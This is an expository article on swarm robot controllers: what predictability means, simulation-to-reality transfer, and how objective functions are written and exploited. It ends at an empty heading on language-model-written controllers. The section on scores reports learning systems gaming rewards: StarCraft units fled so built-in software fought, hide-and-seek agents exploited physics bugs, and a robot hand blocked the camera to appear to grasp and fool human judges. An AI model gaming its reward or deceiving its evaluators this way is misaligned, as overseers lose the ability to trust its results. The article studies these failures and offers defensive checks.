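# Hand-designed and automatically designed swarm controllers and their predictability

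## Swarm controllers and four meanings of predictability

A robot swarm is a group of robots that works on a shared task without a commander. Usually, every robot runs the same program, acts only on what its own sensors detect nearby, and has a role that another robot could take over. The definition in *Recent trends in robot learning and evolution for swarm robotics* (2023), a review of the field, also rules out any outside computer that steers the group, because it would be a single point of failure. Researchers call the program on each robot the controller, or control software. The collective behaviour is what the robots do as a group, such as gathering on one spot or carrying items to a nest. It arises from encounters among the robots and between the robots and their surroundings, and no line of the controller specifies it.

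The attraction of robot swarms is robustness. A swarm should keep working after losing a few members, at different sizes and in unmapped places. *Towards applied swarm robotics* (Kegeleirs and Birattari, 2025) warns that researchers often assume these properties instead of checking them. It also reports that, as of June 2025, nobody had announced a commercial or industrial deployment of a robot swarm.

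People outside the field use the word "swarm" more loosely. *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (Vega and Nowzari, 2025) describes a light show in which several hundred drones draw a bird in the sky. Engineers tend to call this a swarm because the coordination succeeds, while biologists tend not to because they care about how the pattern came about. The biologists' point is the useful one for prediction. If each drone follows a script, anyone who has the script knows the outcome, whereas a swarm in the strict sense has no script.

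### Why one robot's program says so little about the group

A controller is a loop that reads the sensors, computes, sets the speed of the wheels (and on some robots switches a signal on or off), and starts again. The mission, however, is defined for the group, for example "gather on the black patch" or "bring back as many items as possible". No general recipe exists for getting from the mission to the loop. According to Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design*, this is because the designer cannot know in advance which robots will meet or when, since that depends on accidents during the run. Birattari, Ligot and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Off-Line Design of Robot Swarms*, conclude that ordinary software engineering, which derives the parts from a specification of the whole, does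 not apply here, although special methods work for particular classes of mission under restrictive assumptions.

Predicting what a swarm will do from its finished controller is also hard. Dixon, Winfield and colleagues (2012) noted that designers often cannot predict the overall behaviour from the local control algorithms alone, or rule out unwanted behaviour alongside the wanted kind. Vega and Nowzari describe a common view of emergence, that the only way to learn the outcome is to "press play and find out", which in practice means running a simulation. *Analytical Swarm Chemistry* (2025) suggests that this difficulty probably explains why, after decades of research, so few users choose a swarm over a tightly coordinated robot team or a single sophisticated machine.

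### Specification, development, deployment

Bozhinoski and Birattari (2022), in *Towards an integrated automatic design process for robot swarms*, divide the work into a cycle of three phases. In specification, the designer describes what the robots can do, where they will operate, what they should achieve and under which constraints, and turns this into an objective function, a formula that scores the swarm's performance. Development produces the controller, usually in simulation. Deployment moves the controller onto the robots and puts them to work. They find that specification is the weak phase because designers mostly specify missions informally, so nobody can check afterwards whether the swarm met its requirements.

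Development comes in three main forms, which differ in where the human stands. In manual design a person writes the controller, watches the swarm in simulation, revises, and repeats until satisfied. In semi-automatic design an optimiser does the searching while a person steers it for the particular mission, for instance by inspecting a result, changing a parameter or the objective function, and restarting. In automatic off-line design the person specifies the mission and then keeps out. The optimiser tries candidate controllers in simulation, and the robots receive whatever it settles on. ("Off-line" means before deployment; on-line methods keep changing the controller while the swarm works.)

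Birattari and colleagues illustrate automatic design with an imaginary gardener, Fiorella, who takes a van full of robots to three or four customers a day. Her computers design a controller for each garden while she drives, and she has no time to inspect it or test it on the lawn. They add that if she had only one garden, she would do better with manual or semi-automatic design, because an automatic method is worth building only for a stream of missions.

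The distinction between semi-automatic and fully automatic design matters most when comparing results. Suppose a researcher evolves a foraging controller, sees the robots huddle in a corner, adds a penalty for huddling, and reruns the optimiser five times before publishing. Part of the final score is then due to the researcher's insight, and a user who has only the optimiser will not get that part. Birattari and colleagues complain that articles usually report only the final setting, not how many attempts preceded it. Researchers also rarely repeat the whole process from scratch, because independent trials are hard to arrange with a human in the loop, so readers learn little from the published result about how reliably the method works. A fair comparison gives every method the same missions, simulator and computing budget, and forbids adjustments for individual missions. Semi-automatic design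 is not necessarily worse, and Hasselmann and colleagues grant that it has handled more complex missions than fully automatic methods can.

### The e-puck, its reference model and the arena

Much of the comparative evidence comes from one laboratory, IRIDIA at the Université libre de Bruxelles, and from one robot, the e-puck. IRIDIA also developed AutoMoDe, a family of automatic design methods tested in many of the comparisons, which is a reason for caution when AutoMoDe does well. The e-puck is a two-wheeled robot 70 mm across and 50 mm tall. IRIDIA's version adds a small Linux computer and a "range-and-bearing" board that detects other e-pucks within roughly 0.7 m and estimates where they are.

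A controller never touches this hardware directly. It works through a reference model, a fixed list of the variables it may read and set. The version behind most of the experiments is RM 1.1, which Ligot and Birattari (2022), in *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms*, give in full:

| Part of the robot | Variable | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity sensors | 8 readings | 0 to 1 |
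| Light sensors | 8 readings | 0 to 1 |
| Ground sensors | 3 readings | white, grey or black |
| Range-and-bearing board | number of neighbours, *n* | 0 to 19 |
| Range-and-bearing board | vector *V* towards the neighbours | length 0.5 to 20, any direction |
| Wheels (output) | left and right speed | −0.12 to 0.12 m/s |

The vector $V$ is the sum of one arrow for each neighbour in range. The arrow for neighbour $m$, at distance $r_m$ and bearing $b_m$, points towards it and has length $1/(1+r_m)$, so $V$ tends to point to where neighbours are close and numerous. With no neighbours in range, $V$ has length 1 and points straight ahead. The model includes no map, position or message channel. A later version, RM 2, adds a one-bit broadcast.

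These variables update every 100 milliseconds. At full speed an e-puck covers 1.2 cm in that time. In a two-minute run each robot goes through 1,200 updates, so a swarm of 20 makes 24,000 small decisions, many of which change what another robot detects next.

In 2021, Hasselmann and colleagues ran experiments with 20 e-puck robots in a walled, twelve-sided arena of 4.91 square metres, about two and a half metres across. The floor was grey with black and white patches, and some missions added a lamp. An overhead camera tracked the robots to compute the score but sent them no information. The researchers ran the simulations in ARGoS, a simulator built for swarms, and could transfer a controller from it to the robots without changing it.

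The set-up has limits. Kegeleirs and Birattari describe the e-puck's sensors as noisy and its hardware as outdated, and they point out that laboratory swarms are dense while many proposed applications would spread robots thinly. A "foraging" e-puck doesn't carry objects; the computer counts an item when the robot drives over a black patch and then a white one. Researchers still use e-pucks, however. *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026) reports tests on eight physical e-pucks, with a different simulator, Webots. Results from this test bed are good evidence about how design methods compare under equal conditions, but much weaker evidence about large machines outdoors.

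### Four questions inside one word

When somebody calls a controller predictable, they may be answering any of four questions.

One meaning of predictability is that a controller's score can be forecast, such as how many items the swarm will bring home or how many robots will end up on the patch. A forecast can be accurate even if nobody understands the controller, and it can be accurate on average even if single runs vary widely. Researchers usually take the score from the design model, the simulation in which the controller was designed, and expect a similar score in reality.

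Transfer is the separate question of whether real robots behave as the simulated ones did. The reality gap, meaning the differences between simulation and the real world, can make a controller do worse on real robots. Some differences always remain, and Ligot and Birattari stress that they hurt some controllers far more than others. This can cause a rank inversion, where the better of two controllers in simulation does worse than the other on the robots. A forecast may be sound even when behaviour changes between simulation and reality, for example if an engineer knows from experience that a certain kind of controller loses about a quarter of its score on real robots.

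Predictability can also mean legibility, which is whether a person can read the program and say what it will do. The simplest neural networks in the 2021 experiments connect 25 inputs (one of them a constant) to two wheel speeds through 50 numerical weights, and a reader will not be able to tell from those weights that the task is foraging. By contrast, a controller with four named behaviours and a few rules for switching between them fits on a page. But even a reader who knows exactly what one robot will do in every situation may have no idea what twenty of them will do together.

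Finally, a person may want a guarantee that the swarm will never leave an area, or that it will always reconnect. Such a guarantee has to hold for every starting arrangement and every swarm size it covers. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018), a survey, explains that testing cannot provide this because each field test or simulation covers only one particular instance of the swarm's behaviour. Even a proof for *n* robots may not hold for one more or one fewer. Proof gives the strongest support for what can be called assurability, the degree to which evidence justifies confidence, before use, that a controller will stay within stated limits. Tests and simulations also support it, but less strongly.

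### A controller of four numbers

*Self-organized aggregation without computation* (Gauci, Chen and colleagues, 2014) presented a controller that shows how far the answers can differ. It gathers scattered e-puck robots into one cluster. Each robot has no memory and a single sensor, which detects whether another robot is directly ahead. The whole controller is four numbers, (−0.7, −1, 1, −1). The first two are the left and right wheel speeds, as fractions of the maximum, when no robot is ahead, and the last two are the speeds when one is. A robot with nothing in view therefore reverses around a circle with a radius of about 14 cm, and a robot that detects another spins on the spot.

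Anyone can read this controller, but hardly anyone would guess from it that the robots gather. In simulation, at least 1,000 robots consistently formed a single cluster, and over 30 trials with 40 real e-pucks, 98.6% of the robots ended up in one cluster. The controller transferred very well to real robots, and a forecast that nearly all of them would gather would have been right.

The controller does not guarantee aggregation. Daymude, Harasha and colleagues (2021), in *Deadlock and Noise in Self-Organized Aggregation Without Computation*, proved that for any number of robots above three there is a starting arrangement from which the swarm never gathers. In this arrangement, the robots stand back to back in pairs, with one group of three if the number is odd. No robot detects another, so they all try to reverse and block one another forever. They add that real e-pucks do not show these deadlocks,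 because collisions and slipping wheels shake them loose.

Steinberg and Solovey (2025), in *Impossibility of Self-Organized Aggregation without Computation*, proved that no choice of the controller's four numbers gathers every swarm from every start. They sorted all controllers of this type into 36 categories by how the robot moves in each of its two states, and found a counterexample for every category. They also found a gap in the 2014 proof that the original controller always brings two robots together: the pair can follow each other around the same circle without either ever detecting the other. The original controller failed in 4.24% of 10,000 simulated random starts with two robots. The impossibility proof assumes perfect sensors and wheels that never slip, so it does not establish how often real robots would fail. It does rule out a guarantee that the robots will always gather, which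 is what matters for a safety limit.

Those four numbers came from an exhaustive search, but a controller written by hand can also be hard to predict. One example is the Alpha algorithm, which is meant to keep a moving swarm within wireless range. Each robot drives forward by default, turns around if it loses a connection and has fewer than a set number left, and turns in a random direction when it regains one. *Symmetry Reduction Enables Model Checking of More Complex Emergent Behaviours* (Antuña, Araiza-Illan and colleagues, 2015) used a model checker, a program that works through every state a system can reach, to test whether all robots in a simplified version would eventually be connected. With three robots on a five-by-five grid, the checker found a run in which all three travel south in an endless loop and one never rejoins. This particular run could not happen in a real field, because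 endless travel on so small a grid requires its opposite edges to join up. Still, the rules do not ensure that stragglers turn back and the group holds together, even though a plain reading suggests they do.

Hand-written code can also be highly predictable but of little use. Hasselmann and colleagues included a random walk as a baseline, in which each robot drives straight until it meets an obstacle, turns for a random time, and drives on. The robots behaved almost identically in simulation and in reality, and scored poorly in both.

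Buyers and commanders of military drone swarms have reason to keep the four questions apart, because different people depend on different answers. An official who chooses between two bids by their simulated scores may buy the worse one if a rank inversion occurs. A successful trial on one airframe does not settle how the same controller will perform on another, a problem Kegeleirs and Birattari call the deployment gap. A safety reviewer may want a program a person can read. A commander who sends the swarm out near friendly troops or civilians needs limits on its behavior that hold even in untested situations, which a good average score does not provide. Writing about drones in general, Kegeleirs and Birattari attribute much of the reluctance of regulators and operators to uncertainty about what swarms will do and to the opacity of their collective decisions. The robot experiments above all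 used small, slow wheeled machines on a flat floor, so they can help identify what to test on aircraft, armed or unarmed, but only tests on the aircraft themselves can provide the answers.

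## Stating the mission as a score

In automatic design, the optimiser selects controllers using only the objective function. If that function leaves out collisions, a controller that collects 40 items while ramming other robots scores the same as one that collects 40 without ramming them, and chance determines which one the user receives. Someone writing the controller by hand would probably notice the ramming and fix it, but in fully automatic design nobody is watching for such behaviour.

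### Formulas from published missions

Hasselmann and colleagues published a formula for each mission in their 2021 experiments, which all used 20 robots. In the table, $I_i(t)$ is 1 if robot $i$ is in the target area at time $t$ and 0 otherwise, $N$ is the number of robots, and $T$ is the length of the run.

| Mission | Task | Score | $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homing | gather on a black patch | $\sum_{i=1}^{N} I_i(T)$: robots on the patch at the end | 120 s |
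| Shelter | gather in a shelter with three walls | $\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{N} I_i(t)$: robots inside, summed over time | 180 s |
| Foraging | travel between food sources and a nest | $K$: round trips completed | 180 s |
| Directional gate | pass through a gate from north to south | $K-K'$: correct crossings minus wrong ones | 120 s |

Counting the robots on the target at the end of a run can rank two controllers differently from summing that count over time. For example, with one controller, 18 of 20 robots reach the target at second 115 of a 120-second run and stay. With another, 12 robots arrive at second 20 and stay, and the other eight never arrive. The first controller has the higher end count, 18 to 12, but summed over time it collects only 18 × 5 = 90 robot-seconds, while the second collects 12 × 100 = 1,200. The end count is the right formula if the robots have to be inside before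 a door shuts, and the time sum is right if they are there to take measurements. A customer who asks for robots that "gather on the black patch" hasn't specified which of these they need, so the person writing the formula makes that choice for them.

The gate formula involves a different decision, which is how heavily to weigh mistakes against successes. Subtracting $K'$ makes each wrong crossing cancel one correct crossing, so a busy swarm with 30 correct and 25 wrong crossings scores 5, the same as a careful swarm with 5 correct crossings and no wrong ones. With a general weight, $K-\lambda K'$, the busy swarm scores $30-25\lambda$ and the careful swarm still scores 5, so they tie only at $\lambda=1$, and any heavier weight on mistakes puts the careful swarm ahead. A wrong crossing does no harm on a laboratory floor, but if $K'$ counted drones entering airspace closed to them, few commanders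 would accept one violation for each extra success. Scoring the share of correct crossings would give the busy swarm 55% and the careful one 100%, but it would also give 100% to a swarm that crosses once, correctly, and then stops.

A score may omit even a prohibition stated in the mission's name. *Show me what you want* (Gharbi, Kuckling and colleagues, 2023) includes a mission called coverage with forbidden areas, in which 20 robots must spread out while avoiding three black circles. The score is $250-E[d(T)]$, where $d(T)$ is the distance from a random point of the arena to the nearest robot outside the circles when the run ends. Robots on a black circle at that moment are not counted, but crossing the circles earlier in the run doesn't lower the score.

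### Good scores by unwanted means

*Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019) distinguishes side effects, where a system does its job but causes damage on the way, from reward hacking, where the optimiser raises the score without the job getting done.

*Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms* (Kraus and Kuckling, 2026) reports a mild swarm case of the latter kind. Three simulated TurtleBot 4 robots had to move as fast as possible in an empty arena and were scored on their average forward speed. A person demonstrating the task sent the robots straight across the arena until they met a wall, where they stopped and turned. Reinforcement learning, which improves a controller by trial and error from a reward, usually produced robots that drove in circles so tight that they were practically turning on the spot. They never had to stop for a wall, so their average speed stayed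 high. The brief allowed this, but if someone had chosen speed as a stand-in for patrolling the arena, the robots would have scored well without patrolling it.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects first-hand accounts of such surprises, including one about a combat benchmark built on the video game StarCraft II, in which a separate learning program controls each unit of an army. The researchers rewarded damage to enemy units, some of which had shields that grow back. The teams learned to hold off from killing these enemies, let the shields recover, and damage them again. In other experiments on the benchmark, the researchers dropped such intermediate rewards. The remaining rewards rose during training, but when somebody looked at the behaviour, the units were running out of the zone in which the learning programs controlled them, and the game's own competent software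 was taking over and fighting the battle. The researchers had to repair the simulator's boundary rather than change the score.

The simulator can also hide a side effect. In *Evolving Multi-Objective Neural Network Controllers for Robot Swarms*, Mason and Hauert (2023) rewarded simulated robots for speed, among other things, but included no term for collisions. This omission had no visible effect in their simple training simulator, which prevented all collisions. In a second simulator with realistic physics, the fast robots hit one another, overturned and got stuck. The researchers solved this by cutting the maximum wheel speed from 80 to 60 radians per second.

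When each robot learns from its own reward, the designer must also translate the swarm's score into rewards for individual robots, because a single robot cannot observe how many items the whole swarm has collected. *Modular Reinforcement Learning For Cooperative Swarms* (2026) describes rewards based on how long a robot spends on useful work and how long on resolving collisions. Self-interested versions of these rewards generally do not align with the swarm's goal, but difference rewards, which credit a robot with how much worse the swarm would have done without it, guarantee alignment. This guarantee only covers alignment with the swarm's score, so the designer must still ensure that the score matches the mission.

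### Scores that lead the search into a dead end

A formula can describe success correctly and still be hard to optimise. Gomes and colleagues, in *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013), evolved controllers for five simulated robots that had to share one charging station, which held one robot at a time. Each robot started with 1,000 units of energy and spent 5 per second at rest or 10 at full speed, in a run of 250 seconds. The score was

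$$F = 0.9\cdot(\text{share of robots alive at the end}) + 0.1\cdot(\text{average energy over the run}),$$

with energy as a fraction of a full battery. The obvious score would have been the number of survivors alone, but only about 1% of random controllers keep even one robot alive to the end, so nearly all candidates would have tied at zero. The energy term is there to give the optimiser something to climb.

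It also created a trap by rewarding robots for standing still. Robots that drive at full speed and never find the charger run out of energy after 100 seconds. Their average energy over the run is 0.2, which gives a score of 0.02. Robots that stand still last 200 seconds and score 0.04, twice as much, although they too run out of energy 50 seconds before the end. Of 30 evolutionary runs, 10 came close to the maximum score and 10 never produced a controller that consistently kept even one robot alive. In the low-scoring runs, Gomes and colleagues found swarms that barely moved until their batteries ran out, and swarms in which one robot stayed on the charger until the end while the other four ran out of energy. A search for novelty, which ignores the mission score, avoided these traps.

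*Innate Motivation for Robot Swarms by Minimizing Surprise* (2024) states that a loose formula allows unwanted behaviour, while one that rewards very specific behaviour may exclude original solutions. The charging example suggests that adding guidance creates a further problem, because the optimiser can raise the score by following any hint about how to succeed, whether or not the swarm completes the mission.

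### Penalties and hard constraints

The usual fix is to subtract points for whatever went wrong. This needs another weight like $\lambda$, and a large one again favors a motionless swarm. If a foraging swarm gains one point per trip and loses $c$ points per collision, standing still scores zero. That beats every controller that loses more points from collisions than it gains from trips, which early in a search may be almost all of them.

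One patch also tends to lead to another. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek that Dharna and colleagues recount, the hiders first won by grabbing a wall and running away with it forever. The researchers added boundaries and a penalty for leaving the play area. Later, the seekers learned to "surf" on boxes and the hiders learned to push ramps out through the boundary walls, both by exploiting faults in the physics engine. When researchers make such repairs after seeing the results, they also make the design process semi-automatic, which brings the reporting problems that Birattari and colleagues complained of.

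A hard constraint rejects any candidate that breaks a rule, however well it scores, so the designer doesn't have to decide how much a violation should count against the score. Gomes and colleagues list the drawbacks of one such scheme, in which only candidates that meet minimum criteria may reproduce. Choosing the criteria requires knowledge of the task. If no candidate in the starting population meets them, the search is effectively random, and the designer may first have to evolve a controller that does. If the criteria are very strict, most small changes to an acceptable controller break them, and the simulations of those changed controllers are wasted. One alternative is to start with a lenient threshold and tighten it as the search proceeds.

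A constraint of this kind is checked only in the simulated runs that the optimiser tries. A controller that breaks the rule in a quarter of its runs has a 6% chance of completing ten runs without a violation, so among thousands of candidates some will pass by chance.

Engineers can instead put the rule on the robot, as a layer that overrides the controller. Kraus and Kuckling did this on real TurtleBots. When the layer detected a possible collision, it made the robot rotate until the way was clear. The simulation did not include the layer, and this affected the robots' behaviour more than any other difference between simulation and reality. Robots that had to gather stopped farther apart than in simulation, and robots that had to drive fast slowed down. In a mission that required a steady moderate speed, the robots did better than in simulation. The override may well be the safer place for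 a rule about collisions, but it then has to be switched on while the optimiser designs the controller.

### Several criteria at once

Many missions have more than one goal, and the simplest way to combine goals is a weighted sum. But the scores may have different units and scales. A time sum can run into thousands of robot-seconds while a foraging score stays in the tens, so the foraging score would barely affect an unweighted total. Rescaling both to run from 0 to 1 helps, but the result still depends on how they are combined. For example, a lopsided controller that scores 0.9 and 0.1 has the same sum as a balanced one that scores 0.5 and 0.5. Multiplying the scores favours the balanced controller (0.25 against 0.09), while the straight-line distance from (0, 0) favours the lopsided one (0.91 against 0.71).

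In *Automatic design of robot swarms under concurrent design criteria*, Garzón Ramos, Pagnozzi and colleagues (2024; journal issue February 2025) tested whether it is better to keep scores separate than to combine them. The swarm had to perform two separately scored tasks in sequence with a single controller. Some of the methods they compared merged the two scores by a weighted sum, by the hypervolume (for two criteria and one candidate, the area of a rectangle whose sides are the scores, measured from a reference point) or by the $l_2$-norm, a straight-line distance. They applied these methods to neural networks and to controllers assembled from ready-made modules. Their new method, Mandarina, also assembles modules but keeps the scores separate. It uses Iterated F-race, an optimiser that tests candidates repeatedly and drops those that rank consistently worse. Because ranks have no units,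 scores in robot-seconds and round trips don't have to be converted to a common scale.

According to Advanced Science News' *Autonomous robot swarms come together to perform a variety of missions* (2024), Garzón Ramos and colleagues used 15 two-task missions and 20 e-pucks with cameras and coloured lights, and Mandarina outperformed all the baselines. They concluded that modular methods and separate scores gave the best results. The comparison rests mainly on simulation, since the team ran only the best controllers on the physical robots, as demonstrations. Mandarina also comes from IRIDIA, the laboratory behind AutoMoDe. Its two criteria were tasks done one after the other, so these experiments did not test a conflict between performance and safety at every moment.

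Mason and Hauert left the choice of weights until after the design. Their neural network receives four distance readings and two numbers for how much the user cares about staying near the centre and about speed. They evolved one network with three robots and three settings of those numbers: all weight on the centre, all on speed, and half on each. Changing the numbers then changed the behaviour without retraining. With all the weight on speed, the robots drove in large circles; with equal weights, they drove in smaller circles near the middle; and with all the weight on the centre, they went there and stayed. The network also worked with ten robots, though all of this was in simulation. The drawback is that every setting is in effect another controller to test, including all the settings between those used in training.

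### Inferring the score from demonstrations

A user who cannot write a formula may still be able to show the result they want. In inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm infers from examples a score that would explain them. Gharbi and colleagues built a method of this kind for swarms, called Demo-Cho. For each mission, the user gives five examples by placing simulated robots where they should end up, using a program called Orchestra.

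Demo-Cho describes an arrangement by the distances from each robot to each black or white region and to its nearest neighbour. A distance $x$ in an arena of diameter $d$ becomes $10^{-2x/d}$, which is 1 at zero distance, 0.1 at half the diameter and 0.01 at the full diameter. The score is a weighted sum of these values, and the method has to find the weights. It starts with a random controller and fits a standard classifier, a support vector machine, to separate the user's arrangements from those the controller produces. The classifier's coefficients become the weights. Chocolate, a member of the AutoMoDe family, then designs a controller for that score. Demo-Cho adds the arrangements this controller produces to the set that the classifier must separate from the user's, and repeats the cycle 50 times.

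On four missions with 20 e-pucks, Demo-Cho did about as well in simulation as Chocolate and a neuroevolution method, EvoStick, both of which had the original formula. All three did worse on real robots than in simulation. On the real robots, they performed similarly on three missions, and Demo-Cho and Chocolate beat EvoStick on the fourth. Demo-Cho used 500,000 simulation runs per design, compared with 10,000 for the others. Its performance was good for a method that never had the formula, although all four missions could be described by a final arrangement of robots.

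The learned weights are less reassuring. For coverage with forbidden areas, Demo-Cho gave the highest weights to having a robot close to each forbidden black circle, although one would expect the score to penalise nearness to the circles and reward distance between robots. The swarms still spread out satisfactorily in that arena, apart from two outliers. But reusing the score in an arena with a different layout would reward robots for approaching the places they should avoid.

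*Automatic design of robot swarms that perform composite missions* (Szpirer, Garzón Ramos and Birattari, 2024) extended the idea to sequences of two missions, again with five demonstrations for each. In one sequence, the demonstrations showed robots gathered in the centre of a white circle. The resulting swarm instead waited near the circle's edge, where the robots could more easily detect the walls and react to the cue for the next task. With an alternative version of the method, the robots got trapped inside the circle because they did not detect the walls. Waiting near the edge was an improvement on the demonstrations, but only a person who knew the purpose of the gathering could recognise it as one.

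Kraus and Kuckling had people demonstrate whole runs by steering the swarm with high-level commands. A second neural network learned to distinguish these runs from the learner's, and the learner earned reward when the second network misclassified its runs as demonstrations. In foraging, the human demonstrations usually scored above 150, while no run of a controller trained directly on the score reached 100. But the imitators only learned to drive around randomly at higher speed. In the gathering mission, the demonstrator brought the robots together quickly and left them parked for the rest of the 51 seconds, and the imitators mostly learned to stay parked. Kraus and Kuckling suspect that the problem lies in the measurements they chose to describe the swarm, so a designer who replaces the scoring formula with demonstrations still has to decide what to measure.

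Having a person judge the results has a similar weakness. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which people watched a simulated robot hand on a screen and judged whether it was grasping an object. The robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be grasping it.

### Checks before a design run

Most of the failures above would have cost little to find on paper or in a few minutes of simulation.

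1. Write down several pairs of imagined runs, decide which run of each pair is better, and only then compute the scores. The two gathering swarms and the two gate swarms are pairs of this kind. If the mission's owner and the formula disagree, change the formula.
2. Work out the score of a swarm that stands still, one that drives in tight circles, one that moves at random, and one in which a single robot takes everything. None of them should look attractive.
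3. For each thing the robots must not do, point to the term or the constraint that covers it, and check that it applies during the whole run.
4. Make sure the simulator can produce the violation in the first place. A collision penalty has no effect in a simulator that blocks collisions. Any safety override on the real robots belongs in the simulation too.
5. Score a few hundred random controllers. If nearly all of them tie, the optimiser will have nothing to follow, and any guiding term added to help it needs to go through the second check again.
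6. Keep a second score in reserve. Gharbi and colleagues suggest that two experts each write a formula for the same mission, one for the design and one for judging the result. A controller that does well on the first and badly on the second has probably exploited something.
7. Fix the formula, date it, and count every later change as human intervention. Dharna and colleagues advise distrusting a new objective even after extensive testing, so somebody should also watch the finished swarm, as the StarCraft researchers did only after the rewards had been rising for a while.

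## Writing a controller by hand or with a language model

People still write most swarm controllers by hand. *AutoMoDe-Chocolate* (Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues, 2015) named trial and error as the usual procedure, and *How foundation models will revolutionize robot swarms* (Strobel, Dorigo and Fritz, 2026) reports that experts still usually specify the robots' interactions manually. A large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, can now write the code too.

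### Trial and error

Suppose a designer wants 20 e-pucks to gather in a single cluster anywhere in the 2.5-metre arena. The designer might first program each robot to drive along the vector $V$ towards its neighbours and stop once three are in range. In simulation, the robots form several clusters and stay there, because the range-and-bearing board reaches only about 0.7 m and robots in one cluster can't detect the next. The designer therefore lets a stopped robot leave at random, with a probability that falls as the number of neighbours rises. In the next simulation, robots leave the small clusters and drive straight back, because $V$ still points there. So the designer makes a departing robot ignore $V$ for ten seconds and runs the simulation again.

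The score would not have led the designer to these repairs. Suppose it counts the robots in the largest cluster at the end of the run. A score of 11 out of 20 robots could result from two settled clusters of 11 and 9, one cluster of 11 with nine robots stuck along the wall, or a cluster that keeps forming and breaking up. Each case needs a different fix, and the designer has to watch the run to know which case it is.

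This procedure is weak because the designer sees only a few runs, in one simulator and usually one arena. If a fault appears in one run out of twenty, there is a 60% chance that ten runs will not show it. The ten-second rule also depends on the size of the arena. At full speed an e-puck covers 1.2 m in that time, which takes it out of range of the old cluster and probably within range of another. In a hall 20 m across, it would usually find no other robots. The code contains no warning about this for the next user. Francesca and colleagues add that the method relies completely on the designer's intuition and skill, so one person's success is weak evidence about what another will produce.

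### Starting from a model of the group

Some researchers begin with a description of the whole swarm and work back to the robot. The oldest of these methods uses rate equations, which track how many robots are in each state and how fast they move between states. In a simple foraging swarm of $N$ robots, $S$ are searching and the rest are carrying items home. If a searching robot finds items at a rate $a$ and a trip home takes $\tau$ seconds on average, then

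$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \frac{N-S}{\tau} - aS,$$

and the numbers settle at $S = N/(1+a\tau)$. With 20 robots, one find per 20 seconds of searching and a 20-second trip, ten robots are searching at any time and the swarm delivers 30 items a minute. Better sensors that doubled the rate of finds would raise this to 40, not 60, because the robots would still have to drive home. A designer can learn this before writing any code.

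The equation assumes that every searching robot is equally likely to find an item, regardless of its position or history. It also predicts 600 deliveries a minute from 400 robots, which would be impossible in a small arena where they block one another. Lerman and Galstyan modelled such interference in 2002. Among the tests of rate equations on real robots that Francesca and colleagues list, the largest used ten small Khepera robots to cluster objects and six to pull sticks out of holes. In groups that small, single runs can differ greatly from the average the equations predict.

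Property-driven design, by Brambilla and colleagues, uses probabilities instead of the average. The designer states a requirement, for example that all robots reach the patch within ten minutes with a probability of at least 0.9, and models the swarm as a set of states with probabilities of moving between them. A model checker computes whether the model meets the requirement. Once it does, the designer writes a robot program to match, first in simulation and then on robots. The model stays small enough to check because it can ignore which robot is which. Twenty robots that are each on or off a patch have over a million possible combinations, but only 21 possible head counts. However, the model then leaves out the robots' positions, so its probabilities have to account for distances and crowding. Brambilla and colleagues tested the method on aggregation and foraging with up to 20 e-pucks.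 The computed probability holds for the model, but there is no proof that the robot program matches the model.

Supervisory control theory, which Lopes and colleagues applied to swarms, deals with the order of events on each robot. The designer lists the possible events, separates those the program can prevent (starting the motors) from those it cannot (a neighbour appearing), and writes rules about which sequences are allowed. Software computes a supervisor that blocks forbidden events, and generates the robot's code from it. This removes the gap between specification and program, a common source of error in the other methods. The designer can therefore predict that a robot will never start one action before finishing another, provided its sensors report events correctly. This prediction does not cover whether the swarm as a whole will sort itself into groups, which Lopes and colleagues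 tested with 26 e-pucks and 42 kilobots (coin-sized robots that move by vibrating). Their 2016 article, *Supervisory control theory applied to swarm robotics*, reports experiments with up to 600 physical robots.

A design pattern is a reusable solution to one class of problem. Reina and colleagues published one in 2015 for swarms that must agree on the best of several options, based on how honeybees choose a nest site. Biologists already had equations for the bees' group decision. The pattern converts those equations into the probabilities with which a single robot should adopt, advertise or abandon an option, so a designer can predict whether the swarm will reach agreement and how quickly. It assumes that robots mix well enough for the equations to hold, with corrections for spatial effects. Both case studies in the article were simulations.

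All of these methods require a designer who already understands the collective behaviour well. Francesca and colleagues criticise both property-driven design and supervisory control for needing extensive domain knowledge. A designer with a new mission has no existing equations to borrow, like those for honeybees, and may not know which states belong in the model. In *Automatic Design of Robot Swarms*, Francesca and Birattari (2016) judged manual methods to be "far from a generally applicable solution". In 2026, Strobel and colleagues still treat deriving each robot's behaviour from the desired group behaviour as a fundamental challenge.

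### A fixed rule with tuned numbers

A designer can combine manual and automatic design by fixing the rule by hand and letting an optimiser set a few numbers in it. The four-number aggregation controller is the clearest example. Gauci and colleagues allowed 21 values for each of its four wheel speeds, which gives $21^4 = 194{,}481$ possible controllers, few enough to simulate them all. They also proved that no controller of this type can guarantee aggregation if the sensor's range is too short, so a designer knows before starting a search that the range must be long enough.

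The second task was to push scattered objects together. The sensor had to distinguish a robot, an object and neither, so the controller needed three pairs of wheel speeds, or six numbers. The same grid would have contained about 86 million controllers. Francesca and Birattari recount that Gauci and colleagues instead used an evolutionary algorithm, ran it ten times, and tested the best controller from each run with five e-pucks, compared with 40 e-pucks for aggregation.

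Vásárhelyi and colleagues used this approach outdoors in *Optimized flocking of autonomous drones in confined environments* (2018). They wrote rules that make each drone keep its distance from others, match their velocity and turn away from walls. Their simulation included communication delays and limits on acceleration. An evolutionary algorithm then set 11 parameters, and the team flew 30 quadcopters using the tuned rules, without central control. These flights are better evidence about drone swarms than any experiment with e-pucks, although the drones had a known boundary and nobody was trying to disrupt them.

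Francesca and colleagues call the line between manual and automatic design "somewhat blurred" in Gauci's work. By the definitions used here, the work is closer to manual design, because someone who knew the mission chose the sensor and the form of the rule. An optimiser with the same four numbers would fail on a mission that requires memory. But the restricted form makes the controller's behaviour easier to predict. With four numbers, an engineer can simulate every setting near the chosen one and find out whether a worn wheel would ruin the behaviour. With 11, a full grid would require too many simulations, but varying the numbers one or two at a time is still practical.

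### Controllers written by language models

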